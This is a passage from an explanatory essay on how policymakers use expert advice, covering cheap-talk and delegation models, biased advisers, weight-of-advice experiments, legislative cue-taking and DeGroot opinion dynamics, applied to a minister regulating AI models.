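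Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) used this model to study financial advisers who earn commission. Its formulas give the minister's average squared error. Without advice, the minister does best to choose 0.5, and the error is 0.083. The two-part advice reduces the error to 0.031. Letting the adviser decide reduces it to 0.010, even though the adviser always chooses a level 0.1 too high.

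### Why handing over the decision can beat listening

A minister who delegates the decision accepts a small, constant error in return for the use of everything the adviser knows. If she listens to the adviser and then decides herself, she can correct for the bias but loses most of the information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that leaders do better by delegating, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to their uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes them worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

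However, limiting the adviser's choices can help. In the worked case, the minister does best by letting the adviser choose any level up to 0.9. The table gives the average squared error for three sizes of bias, with the best cap in each case.

| Adviser's bias | Minister listens | Adviser decides | Adviser decides, with a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (cap at 0.9) |
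| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |

If the adviser's bias is 0.3, the minister learns nothing by listening and would rather decide alone than hand over the decision without a cap. The same figures hold for an adviser who wants too little regulation, with a floor in place of the cap.

These results give an unexpected argument for plain deference, because a minister who always adopts the recommended level has in effect delegated the decision. But that policy is hard to keep, because when the adviser recommends 0.6, the minister can work out that the right level is 0.5 and will be tempted to choose it. An adviser who expects this will go back to being vague. The minister therefore needs a binding commitment, such as a law that gives the decision to an agency.

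The comparison also depends on the minister knowing which way the adviser leans. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. A recommendation of 0.5 could then mean that the right level is 0.4 or 0.6, and the minister can do no better than follow it. In Ottaviani's version of this case, advisers name the level they want, within limits of 0.1 and 0.9, and the minister adopts it. Listening then gives an error of 0.009, slightly smaller than the error from delegating without limits. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) also found that a leader who is unsure of the expert's bias may do better to keep the decision.

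The adviser in the worked case also knows the answer perfectly from the start. Deimen and Szalay (2017) instead let the adviser choose what to find out. An adviser who will make the decision investigates what they would like to do. One who has to persuade a leader may gather information that is equally useful to both, and in those cases the leader does better to listen and then decide than to delegate the decision. When the expert is only partly informed, Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, found that neither option is always better, even when the expert's aims are very close to the leader's.

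Many decisions are also yes-or-no choices, which are simpler than choosing a level. If the minister is deciding whether to require tests and would follow the advice anyway, listening and delegating lead to the same result. According to *Accept or reject*, listening is better in these decisions when the leader has relevant private information, because the leader can combine it with the advice. A minister may know, for instance, that an ally is about to require the same tests.

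### What happens when some listeners believe everything

In Crawford and Sobel's model nobody is fooled. Ottaviani added listeners who do whatever the adviser recommends, and assumed that the adviser can't tell them from sceptics, who allow for the bias. The adviser then exaggerates by b/(1 − p), where b is the bias and p is the share of sceptics. If half the audience is sceptical, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 recommends a level 0.2 too high. The sceptics subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth, while the believers choose a level 0.2 too high, which is 0.1 more than the adviser wanted.

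If three-quarters of the audience is sceptical, the exaggeration doubles to 0.4. The adviser always wants to exaggerate a little more to pull the sceptics up, and holds back only to avoid pushing the believers too far. When there are fewer believers, the adviser pushes each of them further before stopping. So teaching some legislators to discount what lobbyists say can leave those who still defer worse off. Ottaviani doubted that this would hold if exaggerated recommendations had to stay on the scale, as they would if there were a real limit on how strict regulation can be.

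### Advice against the adviser's own leaning

A leader who knows an adviser's leaning can learn a lot when the adviser goes against it. The usual source for this point is the political scientist Randall Calvert's 1985 paper *The value of biased information*. The easiest example is the minister who puts the chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability at 30%. Suppose the minister could ask a neutral adviser, someone from the company who would rather say no, or a safety campaigner who would rather say yes.

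| | Says yes if the model has it | Says yes if it doesn't | Minister after a yes | Minister after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral adviser | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Company adviser | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Safety campaigner | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |

A yes from the company has a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 4 from the neutral adviser and 1.6 from the campaigner. A no from the campaigner is equally strong evidence in the other direction, since it is 20 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is not.

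Biased advisers can therefore be more useful than neutral ones. A minister whose threshold for requiring tests is 67% initially plans not to require them, and only a yes from the company can change that. A minister whose threshold is 10% initially plans to require them. A no from the campaigner is easily enough to change that plan, a no from the neutral adviser is just enough, and a no from the company is not enough.

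In both cases, the strongest evidence against the minister's plan comes from an adviser who leans towards it. Calvert concluded that a rational leader should sometimes choose sources that favour the leader's existing plans, although doing so usually looks like self-deception. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where a leader can learn of a serious mistake from a supporter's unexpected objection. But such warnings may be rare. In the table, the company says nothing about 60% of the dangerous models, so its reassurance is weak evidence that a model is safe.

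Leaders also pick advisers to convince other people. In the model in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), a policymaker who only wants information picks an adviser with the same leaning. A policymaker who also needs the votes of a reluctant parliament may pick someone known to be less enthusiastic, because that person's approval is more persuasive.

All of this requires the minister to know which way the adviser leans. Suppose the company secretly stood to gain from a yes, and said yes for 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. After hearing a yes, the minister should then put the chance that the model is dangerous at only 44%, not 90%.

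Making advisers declare their interests can backfire. *Conflicts of Interest* (2009) describes an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers helped other people estimate an unknown value and gained if the estimates were too high. The advisers were more biased when the researchers disclosed this conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advisers feel free to exploit what they knew. In theory, disclosure can also make listeners too suspicious. In the model in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), an adviser who wants a high number may stay silent because they know nothing or because they are hiding evidence for a low one. A leader who knows about the bias will suspect hidden evidence, and will choose too low a number when the adviser knew nothing. The same paper finds that disclosure helps the leader in other cases, so neither result is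 a reason to keep interests secret.

### Two advisers who want opposite things

The minister could instead consult both the company and the campaigner. If they make their mistakes independently and both say yes, the minister's estimate should rise from 30% to 93%. If both say no, it should fall to about 1%. With the numbers in the table, though, the campaigner will say yes and the company will say no for 59% of models. This happens equally often for dangerous and safe models, so the minister learns nothing from it and should stay at 30%.

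The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that opposed advisers can do better than this if each responds to the other. They found that a second adviser who leans the same way as the first doesn't help, but one who leans the other way does, as long as the two aren't both extreme.

Here is a simple rule that uses their idea. A safety organisation wants regulation 0.1 stricter than the right level, and a company wants it 0.1 looser. The safety organisation proposes a level, and the company may ask for a cut. The minister grants only cuts of at least 0.2. If the proposal is right, the company would gain from any smaller cut, so a request for one isn't evidence that the proposal is too high. It would gain nothing from a cut of 0.2 or more, so it will ask for one only if the proposal is too high.

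Suppose the right level is 0.6. If the safety organisation proposes 0.6, the company can accept it or ask for 0.4. The company wants 0.5, so it has no reason to object. If the safety organisation proposes 0.7, the level it really wants, the company will ask for 0.5 and get it. The safety organisation would have done better by telling the truth. (The rule fails when the right level is below 0.2, because the company then can't ask for a large enough cut to punish an exaggeration.)

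Both advisers in this example know the right level. If only the company has seen the test results, the safety organisation can't propose the right level, and no one else can tell when the company is objecting to a correct proposal. Advice from opposing sides works much better when both can examine the evidence.

An intermediary can sometimes serve as the opposing adviser. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior expert through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the junior expert more willing to reveal information, and the minister can end up better off than by delegating the decision.

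More opinions don't always help a leader who can't tell which experts are biased. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, includes a model in which the answer to a question is low, middle or high. Honest experts tell the truth, and biased experts always want the leader to believe "high". If the leader consults only one expert, "low" and "middle" must come from honest experts, so the leader can trust them. But if the leader seeks a second opinion after hearing "high", and at least half of experts are honest, a biased expert has a reason to say "middle" to avoid that second opinion. The leader can then no longer trust "middle", and may learn less than from a single expert.

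Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, also found that one expert can be better than two if the leader worries enough about extreme bias. The problem in Thordal-Le Quement's model comes from experts trying to stop the leader from seeking more advice. A minister can remove that motive by deciding in advance how many experts to consult and keeping to that number whatever the first one says.

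### Why careful advisers may oversimplify

An adviser who shares all the minister's goals may still want to keep the job. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) presents a model in which this alone leads advisers to leave out important conditions. The adviser can say "require tests" or add a condition, such as "require tests if the model can act without human approval". The condition improves the advice only if the adviser is competent, and neither the adviser nor the minister is sure of that.

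Suppose there is a 50% chance that the expert is competent. Simple advice is right half the time whether or not the expert is competent, so the minister learns nothing about the expert from it. Conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and 50% of the time from an incompetent one, or 70% overall. But if it is wrong, the minister's confidence in the expert falls from 50% to 17%. If the minister keeps only experts who seem at least 50% likely to be competent, an expert has a 30% chance of losing the job after giving conditional advice and no chance after giving simple advice. The expert will therefore give simple advice, even though it is worse, if keeping the job matters more than about two-thirds as much to them as the minister getting the decision right.

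Davies was thinking of public health officials early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the public couldn't tell which conditions an expert had left out. He finds that the problem disappears if the expert is sure either to keep the job or to lose it. Appointing experts for a single fixed term would therefore encourage fuller advice, though it would also make bad advisers harder to remove.

### AI companies as advisers

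An AI company knows how it trained its models and where they failed, and it can test them for months before anyone outside sees them. But it can gain as well as lose from regulation. Tests cost money and delay sales, but strict rules can hurt smaller rivals more, and a company may attract investors by saying its models are dangerously powerful. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators that the government should license the most capable AI models. This looked like advice against OpenAI's own interest, but critics said licences would protect the company from competition. A minister should therefore work out which answer would benefit the company for each question. A company that admits its own product failed a safety test is speaking against its interest more clearly than one that calls for rules on the whole industry.

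Under Dessein's result, governments' great uncertainty and companies' much greater knowledge favour letting companies set their own safety standards, but the conflict of interest could also be large, which counts against it. Suppose the minister's threshold for testing is 10%, because the harm would be ten times as bad as the delay. If the company would bear the whole loss from the delay but only a third of the harm, it would test only above 30%. If it would bear a tenth of the harm, it would test only if it were certain that the model was dangerous. Legal liability, concern for reputation and the values of their staff bring companies closer to the minister's view, but nobody knows by how much. The capped version of delegation, in which companies can exceed a legal minimum but not go below it, is safer.

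The minister can also have an outside evaluator rerun the company's tests, since the company could say a model is safe whether or not it is. Even then, the company may choose which results to show. Game theorists writing on an LSE blog argue that true but selective advice is still a major problem, and that an expert's power comes from the information supplied along with a recommendation. If the minister chooses the tests before the company knows the results, the company can't pick the favourable ones. Finding the most knowledgeable adviser doesn't replace these checks, because *Advice and Competence* (2025) finds that in many policy settings more competent advisers give less informative advice.

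### Safety organisations as advisers

Safety organisations have interests even though they don't sell AI products. Many depend on donors who consider AI dangerous, including some who also pay for policy fellowships in Washington. A researcher who decided that the danger was small might need to find another employer. People who already think the risk is high are also more likely to take these jobs. They can be sincere, but a minister should still expect them to call AI dangerous more often than a neutral adviser would.

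This leaning makes a safety organisation's warning weaker evidence than the same warning from someone without it, but it doesn't make the warning false. Critics sometimes treat these organisations' funding as a refutation, which would be a mistake even if the funding had shaped the organisations' opinions. The minister can learn more when an organisation goes against its leaning, for example by saying that a particular model is harmless or by opposing a strict law because it wouldn't work. An organisation may also lean the other way on some questions. It may hesitate to criticise a company if it needs that company's permission to test models, or if its staff hope to work there.

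The two kinds of interest are probably not equal in size, since a delayed release can cost a company far more than any safety organisation spends in a year. But money is a poor measure of bias, because people also defend causes they have given their careers to. A minister can estimate each side's bias more directly by recording what it says about many models and how often later tests confirm it. The percentages in the table were invented, and a department that kept such records could replace them with real ones.

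## Do decision-makers in fact follow expert advice?

The minister in the earlier examples always gave advice the weight it deserved. In laboratory studies, most people give it less.

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers measure the adviser's influence with a fraction called the weight of advice:

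weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the minister guesses that a company will need 12 months to build its next AI model, the adviser says 22, and the minister settles on 16. The minister has moved 4 of the 10 months between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.4. Ignoring the adviser would give a weight of 0, and full deference would give a weight of 1.

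*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. It compared this with 0.5, the best weight when the participant and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. In that case the shortfall does little harm. If each is typically off by 12 months, a weight of 0.5 reduces the typical error to 8.5 months and a weight of 0.39 reduces it to 8.7.

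The shortfall matters more when the adviser is better than the person being advised. If the adviser is typically out by only 6 months, the best weight is 0.8, which gives a typical error of 5.4 months. When researchers described an adviser in a way that suggested good advice, participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.48. A minister who used that weight would typically be out by 6.9 months, which is worse than copying the adviser's number. This is a practical argument for preemption, since people who weigh an expert's view against their own tend to give their own too much weight.

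Participants also distinguished surprisingly little between advisers. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice and 0.37 when it gave no indication of quality. The 0.48 figure for good advisers may be too high, because studies that found less advice-taking seem to be missing from the literature. Bailey and colleagues' correction for the missing studies lowers it to 0.41.

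These averages of about 40% combine different responses to advice. In a pooled analysis of more than 100,000 judgements, people most often compromised between their own view and the advice, but they also often ignored it altogether. Deference in the strict sense, adopting the advice in full, was fairly rare.

According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people took more advice when they trusted the adviser more or had less confidence in their own estimate. But people can underuse advice even when they know how good the adviser is, as Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. Participants still relied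 too much on their own judgement, and the resulting loss was particularly severe with the better advisers.

### What officials do with research findings

Unlike people judging distances or moving dots, officials have political positions to defend. Lee (2021) tested whether this stops them from listening to experts, in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*. In a national survey, Lee presented US state and local policymakers with established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops and rent control. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited them.

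Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got almost exactly the same results. This checks the calculations but is not a second experiment. The main weakness of Lee's experiment is that it presented the findings as those of experts, so it cannot show whether policymakers found the evidence convincing or simply trusted the experts. The policymakers also only had to answer a survey, not change a policy.

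In *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published on the political science website Good Authority, communication researcher Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. They showed the officials either strong or weak evidence about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it.

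The 232 officials who answered came from a database of more than 15,000, so they may have been unusually interested in research. The strong and weak messages also cited different kinds of sources. For cash assistance, the strong one cited scholarly reviews and the weak one a local news story, so an official who knew nothing about sample sizes could have told them apart by trusting scholars more than reporters.

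That may partly explain why a larger study got a less encouraging result. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less credit to unrepresentative samples, imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, bad evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did.

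Officials can also revise their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, give or take 4, and then reads a study that found a rise of 4 points. The official should now expect a rise of about 3.9 points if the study is accurate to within 1 point, but about 2.3 if it is accurate only to within 10.

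Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people make this distinction. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance projects in developing countries. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each respondent assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, read the results of two hypothetical studies, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the respondent had expected, and how wide the margins of error were.

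Respondents changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified. Respondents were also overconfident, giving a range for the true effect that was 31% narrower than it should have been.

Government policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found that both groups handled new evidence badly, with no significant difference between them. A minister who hands a study to a research adviser may get a better starting estimate but not better judgement of what the study adds. The experiment's main weakness is that the studies were hypothetical and respondents gained nothing by being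 right. It also found an easy way to improve how respondents handled evidence, which was to state how many people a study covered instead of giving the equivalent margin of error.

### Do officials act on what they learn?

The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then see the result of a real study if they gave up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

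Officials who saw a study's result shifted their beliefs towards it, and shifted them further if the study was large, though probably less than they should have. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials responded more to good news, so the optimism that Vivalt and Coville found may not be general.

The second experiment took place at a convention attended by 1,818 mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised adoption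 by only about 4 points among all those invited.

Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, so a costly or disputed policy would probably have spread less. It is also unclear why the mayors adopted the letters, because the national association of municipalities, which they knew and trusted, helped to organise the session. Hjort and colleagues concede that a direct recommendation without supporting evidence might have worked just as well, in which case the experiment measured deference to the organisers.

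*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima 2021) gives some reason to think that the evidence matters too. US state and local education officials predicted how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in a city school district. Some then saw an estimate by researchers, and others saw predictions by fellow officials. Officials moved further towards the researchers' estimate than towards their peers' predictions, but the effect was large and lasting only among those who also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers had produced the estimate. Six weeks later, the average official gave the research a weight of nearly 20% and their own earlier belief the rest.

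The explanation of the method may have worked mainly as a sign that the researchers were competent, rather than by letting officials judge the research for themselves. In another part of the study, the same officials chose between studies to guide a decision. They preferred large studies and studies of places like their own, but they didn't prefer experiments to studies that only observed a correlation, so they seem to have given no credit for the better method. The study's main weakness is that it covered one policy in a district the officials didn't run, and they had no real decision to make.

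### The same findings from a different sender

A more direct test of trust keeps the evidence the same and changes who sends it. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, did this in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. They sent local governments research showing that a better Wikipedia page attracts tourists, then tracked whether the pages changed. The research came from a think tank or newspaper that shared the government's politics, from one on the other side, or from a foreign research institution with no obvious political leaning. A control group received nothing.

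Information from a politically aligned source raised adoption by more than 65% relative to the control group. Information from an opposed source had a small effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The neutral institution's effect was about half that of an aligned think tank, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from either the think tank's effect or zero. Officials were equally likely to open the full information whoever sent it, so the difference in adoption wasn't simply due to officials refusing to read information from opposed sources.

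A follow-up survey of 1,600 local policymakers suggests that some of them didn't believe it. The researchers told them about a study that found that a beneficial-sounding policy did harm. They changed their beliefs much less when the study came from an opposed think tank than when it came from an aligned or neutral one. It can be rational to discount a source with a stake in the decision, but neither side of Spanish politics gains by exaggerating the value of a Wikipedia page. Towns that ignored the opposed source passed up a nearly free way to attract visitors.

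Officials may also value a recommendation that comes without reasons. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 government policymakers and aid staff to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes. They varied the study results for each programme and, separately, whether a local expert recommended it. The government policymakers would accept an estimated effect on school enrolment that was 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert recommended the programme. For comparison, the median effect of 36 real programmes that paid families to send their children to school was 5.1 points.

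That estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A preference for the expert's choice could also be reasonable, since a local expert may know why a programme that worked abroad would fail at home. If that explains the preference, policymakers should give the recommendation less weight when the study comes from their own country. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear sign that they did, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

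### How the public responded to arguments about AI risk

The officials in these experiments mostly saw measured results, such as a change in enrolment. Nobody can measure how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe, so people who warn about it have to rely on arguments. An informal online poll tested such arguments on about 500 members of the American public. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In this main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same.

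Slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them, but the difference could be due to chance. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier, smaller round, the pollsters printed counterarguments below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

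The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising respondents' estimates of the risk. That may be because respondents did defer to the experts, as one reader of the results suggested. The argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while respondents' first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A person who starts at 24% and defers to experts who say 5% should become less worried.

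The poll doesn't show that officials are more open to reason than the public, because the officials received concrete findings about familiar kinds of policy, while the public received a short abstract argument about something that has never happened. Keeping one's view can also be sensible for people who know they can't tell a good argument of this kind from a bad one, as Scott Alexander argued about epistemic learned helplessness.

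### Trust or evidence?

Most of these studies can't tell deference from persuasion, because they varied only the evidence or only the source, or changed both together.

| Study | What differed between the groups or choices | What the result concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee | Whether officials saw experts' findings | Evidence and trust, mixed together |
| Good Authority (232 officials) | Strong or weak evidence | Mostly evidence, though the sources differed too |
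| Vivalt and Coville | How good the news was, and how precise | Evidence |
| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | An invitation to a session on research | Evidence and trust, mixed together |
| Nakajima | Researchers or fellow officials, with or without an explanation | Both, partly separated |
| García-Hombrados and colleagues | Who sent the same findings | Trust |
| Vivalt and colleagues | Study results and an expert's recommendation | Both, separated |
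| Poll on AI risk | Which argument people read | Mostly arguments |

The Spanish experiment gives the clearest evidence that trust matters, since the findings were identical and only the sender changed. But every official who received a message also received the research. A direct test of deference would give all officials the same conclusion but only some of them the reasons for it, and would vary whether they trusted the source. If the reasons made no difference when the source was trusted, that would be strong evidence of deference. The test would also have to include some false conclusions, because officials may follow a trusted source to a false conclusion as readily as to a true one. It still wouldn't show what happens when one legislator passes the conclusion on to another.

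## How does a view spread through an organisation?

Most people who adopt an adviser's view never meet the adviser. They hear it from a colleague, who may have heard it from someone else. In legislatures, this often happens through cue-taking, which means choosing a position by following a colleague who seems to know the subject.

In two classic interview studies from the 1970s, legislators described cues as important to between 40% and 75% of their votes. But legislators make friends with people who already agree with them, so two friends who vote the same way may not have influenced each other.

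### Officemates in a state legislature

The political scientist Adam Zelizer got round this problem by choosing at random which legislators learned about each bill. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes two experiments in an unnamed US state legislature, where he worked for a veterans' caucus, a group of legislators from both parties with an interest in veterans' affairs. Each experiment covered 16 bills, and he briefed legislators in person on four of them, drawn at random for each legislator. He gave them a short research report on what each bill would change and what it would cost. One bill would have helped students in military training whose state scholarships ran out early because they had to take extra classes.

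Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends and always from the same party. For any given bill, chance therefore decided whether a legislator, an officemate, both, or neither received a briefing. Zelizer then looked at which legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly added their names to it. Legislators with no briefing in their office cosponsored about 10% of the time. The table shows how much the briefings raised that rate, based on 2,080 legislator-bill pairs.

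| Who received the briefing | Rise in cosponsorship (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 0.8 to 8.2 |
| An officemate only | 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 6.1 to 17.5 |

The effect on officemates was about 80% as large as the effect on the legislators Zelizer briefed. In a summary for an LSE blog, Zelizer wrote that for every ten legislators whom a report convinced to support a bill, eight of their officemates followed. Three years later, in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he put the figure at about 60%.

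Neither number is precise. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, a 95% range for the ratio runs from under 10% to nearly 500%. The result also depends heavily on the second experiment. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the estimated effect on officemates was zero in the first experiment and 6.4 points in the second. The difference could be due to chance, and the second experiment was better designed to detect cue-taking, because Zelizer never briefed two people in the same office on the same bill. The experiments give fairly good evidence that support for a bill spread between officemates, but only a rough estimate of how much.

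The large effect of briefing both officemates is also uncertain. Zelizer's journal article on the experiments, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), concludes that cues add to other information instead of replacing it. But only 88 of the 2,080 pairs were in this group, and their raw cosponsorship rate was no higher than that of legislators who were briefed when their officemates were not. The extra effect appears only after adjusting for differences in the bills and legislators in each group.

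Officemates seem to have followed each other mainly when they had to take a position. For the 15 bills that reached a vote of the whole chamber, briefing a legislator raised cosponsorship among their officemates by 8.6 points. For the 17 that died in committee, it made almost no difference (0.3 points). Briefings took place in weeks five to eight of the session and began to affect the legislators who received them around week eight or nine, but their officemates didn't respond until week ten or later. Zelizer thinks this looks more like legislators watching and copying their colleagues than like information spreading straight after a briefing. He couldn't observe what officemates told each other, though, so some may have heard the arguments and judged them for themselves.

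The setting probably made it easier for legislators to take cues from each other. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, cosponsoring one demands little, and the briefings came from a caucus that legislators trusted. Zelizer warns that a legislator would probably rely less on an officemate when an issue is prominent and disputed. The legislators had also chosen whom to share an office with. An earlier study used the random allocation of offices in the US Congress and found no meaningful influence between neighbours, which suggests that legislators follow colleagues they trust rather than whoever works next door.

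### When a colleague joins a committee

Christian Fong, another political scientist, began by reading bills before Congress and trying to decide how he would vote. He couldn't make sense of about three-quarters of them. A conservative or liberal legislator may not know what their principles imply about a bill on fishing nets, but may know a like-minded colleague who has studied it.

Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (2020), tested whether members of Congress follow allies who gain expertise in a subject. He used 289 cases between 1979 and 2015 in which a member joined a committee partway through a session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. The new committee member would then learn a lot about one subject while little else in Congress changed. Fong counted as allies the legislators who had often cosponsored the member's bills, and compared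 how often each ally and the member voted the same way on that committee's bills before and after the member joined. He also matched each pair with a similar pair in which neither legislator had joined the committee.

Before the move, allies agreed on 73.5% of these votes. Joining the committee raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95% range about 0.8 to 4.9), or about four votes per ally. The average legislator had about 46 such sources of expertise, counting a colleague once for each committee they sat on. Fong multiplied the number of sources by the votes each one changed, and estimated that cue-taking decides 18.4% of all votes in Congress (95% range 5.4% to 31.5%). This assumes that each source changes a different set of votes. If two allies on the same committee give the same advice, they may both be changing the same four votes, which would make the total too high.

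Fong checked some other explanations. The new committee member's allies also began to vote more like longstanding committee members who had always shared the newcomer's views, which suggests that the newcomer wasn't the only one who changed. The effect was no larger when the new committee member often cosponsored the ally's own bills, as it should have been if allies were giving in to pressure from someone whose support they needed. Agreement also didn't fall when members left a committee. Fong takes this as a sign that general knowledge of a subject is enough to keep a colleague's trust, although it could also mean that people keep following an expert whose knowledge is going out of date.

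The estimated effect was larger between members of different parties (4.5 points) than within a party (1.4 points, which could be chance). Fong argues that an expert in a member's own party usually recommends what the party already wants, so the advice changes nothing. A trusted expert in the other party has more chances to change a vote.

### What happens when people keep talking?

Zelizer and Fong both measured a single step, from one legislator to another. In a government department, a view may pass through several people, some of whom will talk more than once. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this in 1974. Each person gives a fixed weight to their own estimate and to the estimate of everyone they listen to, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with the weighted average.

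Suppose a minister relies on a staffer, who talks to two experts, A and B, about whether an AI model has a dangerous capability.

- The staffer puts a weight of 0.6 on expert A, 0.2 on expert B and 0.2 on his own view.
- Each expert puts 0.9 on their own view and 0.1 on the staffer's.
- The minister puts 0.8 on the staffer's view and 0.2 on her own.

Expert A starts by putting the probability at 80%, expert B at 20%, and the staffer and the minister at 30%.

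| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Staffer | Minister |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 21% | 58% | 30% |
| 2 | 73% | 25% | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 72% | 28% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 70% | 35% | 61% | 61% |
| 10 | 66% | 45% | 61% | 61% |
| Long run | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The minister ends up at 61% without ever speaking to an expert. To see where that number comes from, call each person's long-run influence *a*, *b*, *s* and *m*, for expert A, expert B, the staffer and the minister. A person's influence is the share of the final figure that comes from their starting estimate. One more round of talk wouldn't change the final figure, so each person's influence must equal the influence of everyone who listens to them, multiplied by the weight each listener gives them:

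a = 0.9a + 0.6s, so a = 6s

b = 0.9b + 0.2s, so b = 2s

m = 0.2m, so m = 0

The four shares add up to 1, so *s* is one-ninth. Expert A therefore has two-thirds of the influence, expert B two-ninths, the staffer one-ninth and the minister none. The final figure is two-thirds of 80%, plus two-ninths of 20%, plus one-ninth of 30%, which comes to 61%.

The minister has no influence because nobody in the network listens to her. She still makes the decision, but her starting view has no effect on her final one. Expert A has three times as much influence as expert B only because the staffer gives A three times the weight. If the staffer chose A for being a better speaker, the minister would be relying on that choice without knowing he had made it.

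Stubborn people also gain influence at the expense of those who listen carefully and change their minds. If expert B put a weight of 0.95 on their own view instead of 0.9, B's share would rise from 22% to 36%, even though B knew no more than before.

By the end, all four people give the same answer. Most of that answer comes from expert A, so if the four had started out equally accurate, with unrelated errors, it would be only about as accurate as the average of two of their original estimates.

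The minister will usually have to decide before everyone agrees, so it matters whom she talks to. Suppose she splits the 0.8 equally between the staffer and expert B. She will still end up at 61% in the long run, but after three rounds she will be at 42% instead of 59%. If her threshold for requiring tests were 50%, those conversations would change her decision that week.

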